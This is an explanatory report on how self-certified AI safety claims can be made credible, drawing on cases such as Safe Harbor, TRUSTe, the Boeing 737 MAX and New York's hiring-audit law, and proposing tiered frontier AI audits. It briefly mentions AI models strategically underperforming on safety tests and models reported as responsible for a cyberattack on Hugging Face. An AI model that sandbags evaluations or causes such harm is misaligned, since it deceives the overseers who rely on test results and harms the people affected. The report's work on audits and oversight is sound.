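# Making Self-Certified AI Safety Claims Credible: Independent Review, Community Voice and Whistleblower Protection

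## What is a self-certified AI safety claim, and why is it hard to check?

AI companies publish statements about how safe their systems are. Some are about a single model, for example which dangerous tasks it can perform or how well its filters stop misuse. Others are about the company itself, such as a promise to run certain tests before every release. Governments, customers and the public rely on these statements because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, know far more about those models than anyone else. Usually the company that makes the statement also designed the tests, ran them, read the results and decided that the system was safe enough to release.

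Self-certification is a company's own declaration, made without outside approval, that its product or conduct meets a safety standard. In AI, the company has often written the standard too. The term is slightly odd because certification normally involves an outsider. In the US Commerce Department telecommunications agency NTIA's policy document *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), certification means a statement by an independent body that a system has met criteria fixed in advance.

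People who work on product standards sort assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, which self-certification relies on, the maker examines its own product. In a second-party assessment, a customer examines it, as when a bank tests a chatbot before buying it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is neither maker nor buyer, but the maker often chooses and pays the assessor, which leaves doubt about the assessor's independence.

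Assessors also do two different jobs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which argues for outside audits of the leading developers, separates verification from evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation measures the properties of a system or an organisation, such as what a trained model can do.

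### What the claims look like

Developers make safety claims mainly in two kinds of documents. A safety framework contains a developer's rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. A system card describes one model's tests, risks and safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, is a safety framework from the company behind the Claude models. It covers a safety roadmap, periodic "Risk Reports", outside review of those reports, and governance. Many of the claims in such a document are promises. For example, Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in who sits on the company's board. In April 2026, the company gave the Trust the power to request external review of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Anyone can read that promise, but outsiders can't know whether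 the trustees have ever requested a review or rejected a reviewer unless somebody tells them.

An example is the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety framework. According to OpenAI, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also said it had significantly strengthened its protections in response. The system card opens with the same overview (OpenAI, 2026).

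The announcement claims that the product is dangerous and that its protections are stronger, and readers have different grounds for believing each claim. Admitting that a product is dangerous invites regulation and scares off some customers, so the admission is somewhat credible, although a reputation for power also attracts customers. Any company in OpenAI's position would want to claim stronger protections, whether or not it had them.

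### Different claims need different evidence

OpenAI's finding that Astra is at the Critical level is a claim about test results. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's pre-release update, describes how the company applied its own threshold to its own model. To check such a result, an outsider would need the test tasks, the exact version of the model, the tools and time it had, the number of attempts and all the scores. Being able to rerun the tests would be better still. It is harder to check a claim that a model lacks a capability than a claim that it has one. A single successful break-in shows that a model can break into a system, but even a hundred failures show only that it did not manage it under those conditions. Brundage and colleagues also expect strategic underperformance in tests to become more likely as models grow more capable.

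Safeguards are the barriers around a model, and claims about them can be false even when every capability test is accurate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one underlying model in two configurations with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Testing the underlying model's knowledge of biology therefore reveals little about what a member of the public could get out of Fable. To find that out, an assessor needs skilled people to attack the version customers use, and records of how often the filters missed something. When a company limits a capability to selected users, as OpenAI initially did with Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions, the assessor also needs evidence of who got access and how the company vetted them.

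A company's claim to have followed its own rules can be checked against dated test reports, minutes of release decisions, messages between the safety team and management, and interviews with the staff concerned. Of all the claims, this kind is the most like what financial auditors already examine, but confirming it establishes the least about safety. An Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, points out in its guide to the new laws that this auditor will check whether the developer followed the required processes, not whether its models are safe. A developer could therefore pass the audit by following weak rules.

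The claim readers care about most is that the overall risk is low or acceptable. No single test can confirm this, because it is a judgement that combines test results, safeguards and conduct with assumptions about who might attack and how, and compares the result with a chosen level of risk. An outsider would want to see the whole argument and its assumptions, the record of past incidents, and the views of any experts inside the company who disagreed. Even then, two competent reviewers could reach different answers, because they may disagree about how much risk is acceptable as well as about the facts.

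### Why outsiders cannot simply look

The company holds nearly all the evidence described in the last few paragraphs. Economists call this information asymmetry, which means that one party knows something that matters to another party who can't easily find it out. The company also has reasons to interpret that evidence favorably. Brundage and colleagues describe developers as competing on capability, speed and market position while deciding for themselves when a system is too risky to release. They also cite pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule.

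The asymmetry does harm even if no one lies. A careless developer can publish much the same safety claims as a careful one without paying for long testing and strong safeguards. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart have no reason to pay more for the careful developer's product, so being careful puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. Brundage and colleagues call this adverse selection, and they argue that audits would let careful companies prove that they are careful. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems or promote such assessments, so they have a stake in audits, although the argument about adverse selection does not depend on that stake.

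Requiring companies to publish more would help. A dated public statement gives researchers, rivals and former employees something definite to contradict, and Brundage and colleagues agree that developers could and should disclose more than they do. But some of the relevant facts have to stay secret. Developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to help make a biological or chemical weapon, because those details would help people who want to make one. Outsiders also can't test a model that a company uses only internally.

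Even in a long system card, the company decides what to include, and readers cannot see whether it softened a bad result or left one out. Much of what companies do publish also needs an expert to interpret it, because a score means little to someone who does not know how hard the test was or whether success in it carries over to real use.

Published claims also go out of date. On 22 September, nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI noted in the system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added results for the new versions. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A week later, OpenAI added an appendix on always-on agents built on the same model. OpenAI deserves credit for recording the changes, but the card covered a narrower set of products on launch day.

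Finally, there are things the company itself does not know. In October 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that new models could arrive so quickly that it may not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A developer in that position could publish everything it has and still leave readers as uncertain as its own staff. Someone would have to do more testing to get the missing information.

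### What a check is worth: an illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers give a feel for how far a check can help. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the developers who claim to be safe really are safe. A check exposes a false claim with probability *d*, and it never raises a false alarm about a true one. All the true claims then survive the check, and they make up a share *p* of the total. The false claims make up a share 1 − *p*, of which only a fraction 1 − *d* survive. A claim that has survived is therefore true with probability

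*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

Take 1,000 developers and set *p* at 0.8, so that 800 claims are true and 200 are false.

| Checks (illustrative) | False claims left standing | Probability that a surviving claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800/1,000 = 0.80 |
| One check, *d* = 0.5 | 100 | 800/900 = 0.89 |
| A second, independent check added, *d* = 0.4 | 60 | 800/860 = 0.93 |
| A second check added that fails whenever the first does | 100 | 800/900 = 0.89 |

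In the last row, both reviewers work from the same data, which the company supplied. If the data contain no trace of the fault, neither reviewer can find it. The second reviewer catches only false claims that the first has already caught, so two favourable reports give the public no more assurance than one.

On these assumptions, raising the probability to 0.99 would require the checks together to expose 192 of the 200 false claims, a detection rate of 96%. The probability also depends on how many developers were safe to begin with. If only half were, the first check would raise it to 0.67 and the second, independent one to 0.77. This is a reason to worry about adverse selection, which lowers *p* over time.

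Nobody knows the values of *p* or *d* for frontier AI, real checks raise false alarms, and safety is a matter of degree. The formula also omits deterrence. A developer who expects a serious check may fix the fault or drop the claim before the reviewer arrives.

### Where the law relies on self-assessment

Lawmakers have built first-party assessment into some of the main AI statutes. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest product rules on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to sort job applicants or lenders use to score borrowers. As adopted in 2024, Article 43 of the Act lets the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems use a procedure called internal control. The provider first checks that its quality-management system meets the Act's requirements. It then reviews its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system satisfies the rules on matters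 such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. If satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which manufacturers use to declare that a product meets EU rules. Authorities may ask for the documentation later, but no outside body has to approve it first.

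The main exception among stand-alone systems is biometrics, where the provider needs an outside assessor unless it has fully applied recognised technical standards. AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, goes through the product's approval procedure, which may also involve an outside assessor.

Providers do not yet have to follow the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to the *AI Act Round-Up*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, amendments in effect since 27 July 2026 postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in safety-regulated products. The delay for stand-alone systems is sixteen months.

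A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers make. Developers who have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice write their own safety framework. Before putting one of the riskiest models on the market, they also send the European AI Office a report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. Developers therefore assess their own models, under the Office's supervision. Since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluation, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Office has called "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first step.

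California took a different approach with SB 53, in force since January 2026. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million must write and publish a safety framework. According to METR, the company must then keep the commitments in its framework or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect from January 2027.

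SB 53 makes a company's voluntary promises enforceable, which is a real gain for outsiders. The company still chooses most of what it promises, though, so it can reduce its risk of a violation by promising little, and it can change its promises later. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite of Anthropic's framework acknowledged that earlier versions easily gave the impression that the company was committing to pause development alone under some conditions. The employee defended the new version and welcomed the removal of old requirements that, in their view, had distorted the company's safety work. That view may well be right, but Anthropic was still free to loosen the standard that governs its own conduct.

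### When a claim misleads: the Federal Trade Commission's probe

A company that misdescribes the safety of its product can also face scrutiny under ordinary consumer law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not need a special AI statute to investigate business practices that could be unfair or deceptive, including misleading users.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the start of the probe to that summer. The confirmation came one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House, according to Ruberry (2026) in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. The investigation came amid a series of incidents that the companies had disclosed themselves. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens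 Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, lists OpenAI's July disclosure that two of its models were responsible for a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence ahead of possible litigation. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Investigators could use these records to compare what a company told its customers with what it knew. Other people can't make that comparison because of information asymmetry. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding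 AI safety probe*. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public the same day, and it warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), an FTC official told Reuters that the probe also covers METR, an outside checker that both companies had used to analyse incidents involving their AI agents. The article shows that even basic facts are hard to establish. OpenAI had described its models' contact with government websites as unexpected, but the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, maintained in September that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own.

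The FTC can investigate a company without accusing it of breaking the law, and by 4 November it had announced no formal action against either company. The investigation is also a slow and partial remedy. It began after the incidents, and the FTC's legal test concerns harm to consumers, whereas many claims in a system card concern catastrophes that have not happened. Eight states have gone further against OpenAI. On the day the FTC sent its demands, they sued the company under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. That case could produce a court ruling on whether an AI company's safety claim was deceptive.

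## How has self-certification worked where it has been tried?

Between 2000 and 2015, thousands of American companies declared that they protected Europeans' personal data, and the FTC was supposed to act against those whose declarations were false. The US aviation regulator lets Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's aircraft. New York City lets employers decide whether a law on hiring software applies to them. Outsiders eventually checked all of these arrangements, so there is some evidence of how reliable the companies' statements were.

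### Online privacy: the Safe Harbor list

EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker privacy protection, and the United States has no general privacy law. The US-EU Safe Harbor, agreed in 2000, was a compromise that let an American company receive European data if it adopted seven privacy principles, said so in a public privacy policy, and declared its compliance to the US Department of Commerce once a year.

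The Commerce Department reviewed the paperwork. The FTC could treat a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice, and European data protection authorities could suspend data transfers to a company that was probably breaking the rules. For years, the FTC and the European authorities hardly used these powers. According to the European Commission's *The Functioning of the Safe Harbour from the Perspective of EU Citizens* (2013), the FTC received no complaints in Safe Harbour's first ten years, and the Commission knew of no European authority that had suspended a transfer.

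The problems came to light because Galexia, a private Australian consultancy, checked the whole list. Its report, *The US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2008), compared all 1,597 entries with the companies' own websites. Only 1,109 of the entries were current members. Another 206 organisations falsely claimed on their websites to be members, and more than half of those claims were over a year old. Connolly then tested the current members against one of the seven principles, which covers enforcement and settling disputes.

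| Reason for failing | Members removed | Members left |
|---|---|---|
| (Current members) | | 1,109 |
| Privacy policy could not be opened | 57 | 1,052 |
| Policy did not mention Safe Harbor | 127 | 925 |
| Policy gave no information on who settles disputes | 279 | 646 |
| Dispute service too expensive for consumers | 107 | 539 |
| Dispute service or seal programme had closed, or did not list the company | 34 | 505 |
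| Policy available only on request or with a password | 151 | 354 |
| Misleading seal or claim of official certification | 6 | 348 |

The final figure of 348 is strict and depends partly on Connolly's judgement that arbitrators charging up to $1,200 an hour did not meet the rules' requirement to be "affordable". But the first three tests alone, which anyone with a web browser could have run, ruled out 463 members. Connolly did not examine what any company did with the data, so the rate of compliance with all seven principles is unknown.

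Galexia repeated the count of false membership claims in 2013 and found 427, about twice as many as in 2008. Membership had grown faster, to 3,246, so the number of false claimants per 100 members fell from about 19 to about 13.

The FTC brought its first Safe Harbor cases in 2009. Six of the companies were still advertising certifications they had let lapse. Foley & Lardner's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified* calls the reason for the investigation unclear but points to Connolly's count. Twelve more companies settled in January 2014, less than two months after the European Commission criticised weak enforcement, as Denvil (2014) noted. The law firm Osborne Clarke considered these settlements hardly more than an admonishment, because they prohibited false statements that were already illegal.

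In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Safe Harbor decision. The case was about American surveillance rather than false membership claims, but the judges also addressed self-certification. They accepted it in principle, provided that authorities could effectively detect and punish violations. The court overturned a replacement agreement in 2020 (Scott, 2026, *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*).

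A third version, the Data Privacy Framework, still relies on companies' own declarations and on the FTC. It had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The Supreme Court has since allowed the president to remove an FTC commissioner without cause, and in July the board of European data protection authorities asked for a review of the agreement. American and European officials say the ruling has no practical effect on enforcement.

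### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe, an American company that began as a non-profit, sold websites a privacy seal and relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. Such a seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared sites with and without a TRUSTe seal among about half a million popular websites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up to each site with a new email address to count the resulting spam, and installed the site's downloads to check for spyware. Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and type, and when the comparison covered only sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

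This is the adverse selection that Brundage and colleagues fear in AI. An easily obtained seal is most useful to sites that could not earn trust any other way. Edelman's test is limited because Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and because SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules did not necessarily forbid. But most visitors who saw a "trust" seal would have expected a site without spyware.

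TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every site that did had to change something first. That reply covered only initial certification. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the promised annual recertification more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, which is less than $200 for each check it allegedly skipped. The FTC (2015) also barred the company from misrepresenting its certification process, in an order made final after public comment.

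### Aircraft: the Boeing 737 MAX

Safe Harbor companies made declarations to agencies that rarely looked at them closely. Boeing's arrangement with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, goes further, because some Boeing employees do the regulator's work. Boeing has held an "organization designation authorization" since 2009. At the time of the 737 MAX, this allowed about 1,500 Boeing employees to examine designs and approve documents on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers. An FAA office of a few dozen people supervised them. The FAA could choose to review any item itself, but it delegated more items to Boeing as the project went on.

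The 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the model. Outsiders did not closely examine how Boeing and the FAA had certified the plane until after it was grounded.

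A review team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents did not present MCAS as a complete, integrated function, and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it properly. The team also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers acting on the FAA's behalf.

According to the September 2020 final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee, Boeing employees met in 2013 and discussed the risk that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and one of the employees authorised to act for the FAA agreed. The report also says that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result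 catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within about four seconds. At least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, and none of them told the agency.

The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, two years before the first crash. Of the authorised employees who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing therefore had evidence before the crash that some of the people certifying its aircraft did not feel free to do so honestly.

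Some information reached the FAA but not the people who needed it. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds and made it more powerful, but key FAA certification engineers did not. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Only $243.6 million of that was a criminal fine, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines.

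Some blamed delegation, but an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound, and that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. The committee may be right, since full-time government inspectors could also have missed the danger in MCAS if Boeing had described it to them in the same way. But delegation was supposed to give the regulator access to people with inside knowledge, and several of those people at Boeing did not share what they knew.

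Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each Boeing employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and it assigns these employees FAA advisers. The agency may not delegate certification of a new safety-critical feature until it has examined the assumptions behind the feature, including how quickly pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can move the aircraft's controls without the pilot's command. The Act also prohibits supervisors from interfering with the authorised employees and extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers' workers.

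In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but that retaliation was still possible. The FAA took back the final sign-off on individual MAX jets in 2019 and began returning part of that work to Boeing only in September 2025.

### Hiring software: New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated software to screen applicants or candidates for promotion to hire an independent auditor every year to test it for race and sex bias. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. But each employer decides for itself whether its software falls under the law.

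The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses the score to overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence, including human judgement. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An employer that treats the score as one factor among several can conclude that the law does not apply, and outsiders cannot see how it weighs the score.

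*Null Compliance* (2024) describes what happened in the first months. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The researchers also wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

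The study's title refers to the public's inability to tell why an audit is missing. The employer could be breaking the law, not using such software, or treating its software as exempt. Researchers could therefore count the employers that complied, but couldn't determine how many were required to. Little had changed a year later. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to November 2024, and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

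The published results also look too good. An audit reports impact ratios, which compare how often the software selects different groups. If it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.35/0.50 = 0.7. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports the students found were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

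Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio for software, but a published ratio below 0.8 could be evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. The city's fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost much more.

The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. If all 17 were real, the city's chance of detecting a fault, *d* in the earlier calculation, was about 1/17, or 0.06.

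The department relied on complaints to find violations, but job seekers had little way of knowing that there was anything to complain about. Those who did try to complain might not have got through. When state auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% were misrouted and never reached the department.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, and interview companies or have them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes generally more aggressive enforcement under Sam Levine, who took over the department this year after working at the FTC. It also mentions increases in the department's funding and staff.

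### Why governments keep using self-certification

One reason governments still accept companies' own declarations is a shortage of inspectors. In March 2019, two weeks after the second MAX crash, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all the certification work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The FAA was defending its own system, so the estimate may be high, but even half that many employees would have been hard to recruit.

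Regulators are also short of expertise. The engineers who built a new flight-control system usually understand it best. An inspector who has never worked on one has to learn from them, and the design may change before the inspector catches up. Delegation lets a regulator use the company's experts and save its own for the most dangerous items, but only if it can tell which items those are, which the regulator could not do in the case of MCAS.

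Outside checks are also slow. BBBOnline, a privacy seal run by the Better Business Bureau network, examined applicants in more detail than TRUSTe did. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in Edelman's data (about 1%) were untrustworthy, although with numbers this small its advantage over sites without a seal was not statistically significant. BBBOnline had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates in all, while TRUSTe had more than 1,500 certified sites at once. BBBOnline later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

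Cost matters most to small companies. According to the European Commission, 60% of Safe Harbor members had 250 employees or fewer. An annual outside audit could have cost some of them more than their European business was worth, and the data they handled may have posed little risk.

A public declaration also gives regulators something to enforce. The United States had no general privacy law, so the FTC's power over a Safe Harbor company came largely from the company's own promise to follow the principles. The Future of Privacy Forum (2013), an industry-supported think tank that defended the scheme, interviewed company executives. They named FTC enforcement and the risk to their reputation as significant reasons to comply. One would expect executives to say this, but it is plausible for large, well-known companies.

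People study these cases because something went wrong. Yet no passenger died in an accident on a scheduled US airline between February 2009 and April 2018, while the FAA was delegating certification work widely. That record makes it hard to argue that delegation always leads to disaster, but it doesn't show that delegation made flying safer, because better pilot training, air traffic control and engines all contributed.

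### When self-certification holds up

The best evidence on spot checks comes from tax returns, which are self-certified in much the same way. Kleven and colleagues ran an experiment with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers (*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, 2011). The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it warned randomly selected taxpayers by letter that it might audit them.

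Both the random audits and the letters led people to declare more income, but the source of the information made a bigger difference. Evasion was close to zero for income that employers and banks had also reported to the authority, because this independent data left people much less room to cheat. It was substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported.

Safe Harbor's later history fits with this. After the European Commission asked for closer scrutiny, the share of first-time applicants that the Commerce Department told to fix their privacy policies or paperwork rose from 18% in 2010 to 56% in the first nine months of 2013. The department had probably been letting faulty applications through, since applicants are unlikely to have become three times more careless. But its staff still only read policies and did not check how companies handled data, so the closer scrutiny may have improved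 companies' paperwork more than their practices.

Penalties have to be large enough that the expected fine, given the chance of being caught, exceeds the benefit of a false claim. Suppose an employer in New York faces the maximum fine of $547,500 a year but only a 1 in 17 chance that the city will notice. The expected fine is then about $32,000, which the employer may accept to keep a damaging audit private. The chance of being caught is probably even lower for an employer that posts nothing, because the city has no audit to check. The FTC's orders deter more on a second offence. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 to settle allegations that it had violated an earlier order, while the twelve Safe Harbor companies mostly had to promise not to repeat the conduct.

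Regulators also need to investigate without waiting for a complaint. The FTC received no Safe Harbor complaints in ten years, and *Null Compliance* reports no known complaints under Local Law 144. In neither case did the lack of complaints mean that companies were complying, because victims could not see the violation or did not know whom to tell.

A fixed scope would have helped in New York. If every employer that used hiring software had to register it and explain any claim to an exemption, it would have been easier to tell whether a missing audit was a violation. In Boeing's case, the most useful change would have been a safe way for the authorised employees to report problems directly to the FAA, which the 2020 Act is intended to provide.

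### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The shortage of inspectors has a different cause in AI. Safe Harbor had thousands of members and New York has many thousands of employers, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a regulator could afford to examine each of them every year. It would have more trouble finding qualified people, since many of them already work for the developers.

Boeing's employees at least checked the aircraft against rules the FAA had written. Under those rules, for example, a failure that would destroy an airliner must be so unlikely that none is expected in the life of the whole fleet, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Frontier AI developers mostly write their own thresholds, and there is no agreed method for estimating the probability that a model will help someone build a weapon. AI self-certification therefore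 starts with less outside control than Boeing had even before 2020.

Failures are also easier to see in the older cases. After an aircraft crash, investigators can use the flight recorders to work out what happened. Edelman could count spam by signing up with a new email address. But if someone uses a chatbot to help plan an attack, or a model quietly does poor work on a safety test, there may be no physical evidence, and nobody may know that the model was involved.

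AI development also moves faster than aircraft development. Certification of the 737 MAX took about five years, and the design then stayed much the same until the crashes. OpenAI changed the evaluations in Astra's system card within three weeks of release. Annual recertification, which TRUSTe failed to carry out, would be too slow for a model that its developer may replace within months.

Finally, Safe Harbor, Boeing and New York all relied on correcting mistakes after harm had started. Regulators grounded the MAX after two crashes, and airlines flew it again once Boeing had fixed it. A developer can likewise withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights people have downloaded, and a fine would do little good after a catastrophe.

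## What does an independent review need in order to be believed?

Hiring an outsider is not enough to make a safety claim believable, as TRUSTe's seal and New York's unpublished bias audits show. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a more demanding review called frontier AI auditing. Outside experts would verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep but secure access to non-public information. At the time, most outside evaluators had only the access that any customer has.

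Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as a cyberattack; unintended behaviour, such as a model permanently deleting important files; information security failures, such as the theft of a model; and "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The authors reviewed the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that these categories covered all of them except those that did not involve frontier AI or did little harm. The proposal leaves out slower social changes, such as people losing skills because AI does the work for them. The authors read California's SB 53 and New York's equivalent as not covering the social risks at all, so an auditor who checked only compliance with those laws would have no reason to examine those risks.

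The auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate report on one part can mislead. A company's main product may be well guarded while its staff use an internal model with far wider permissions. Engineers may loosen a filter after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm once it is part of a system that runs for days and uses other software. A company may protect its public service but store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, where a thief could copy them. Auditors would study the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Unexplained computing time might mean that the company has trained a model it has not disclosed.

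The proposal has eight design principles: defined risks, a company-wide view, stated levels of assurance, deep access, continuous monitoring, independent experts, rigorous methods and clear reporting.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors could both report that they found no serious problem, even if one spent three weeks with a model and the other spent three years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much the auditor took on trust. The level describes confidence in the findings, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

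At **AAL-1 (limited assurance)**, the auditor queries several versions of one system, sees its written reasoning, and can switch its safety filters on and off. The company also supplies some internal documents and lets the auditor interview a few key staff. The auditor takes the company's word on most other things, including how it trained the system and whether staff follow the documents. A typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An auditor at this level could easily miss a capability that takes skill to bring out, and would not detect deliberate concealment. METR's review of an Anthropic risk report was among the first at this level.

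**AAL-2** provides moderate assurance. The auditor sees part of the internal workings of several systems, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, past incidents and the paperwork behind release decisions. The auditor also interviews staff from several departments, reruns some of the company's own tests, looks for signs that a model underperforms on purpose, and confirms that the tested model is the one customers get. The auditor can then conclude, for instance, that the company followed its own release rule for a particular launch. This conclusion still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor.

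At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, several audit organisations work with the company for years. They have full access to its models, may question anyone relevant, and can examine any system or decision. Automated monitoring alerts them when something changes. They can conclude that the company has done no secret training run above an agreed size, but they have to trust that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

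**AAL-4 (very high assurance)** is meant to hold up even if a well-funded company is trying to cheat. Independently chosen teams inspect buildings without warning, test hardware for tampering and check logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Insiders can earn a reward for reporting hidden computing power. The review still assumes that nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks or broken well-studied cryptography. The standard is borrowed from arms control, and one suggested future use is verifying an AI agreement between the United States and China.

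| Level | Length | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

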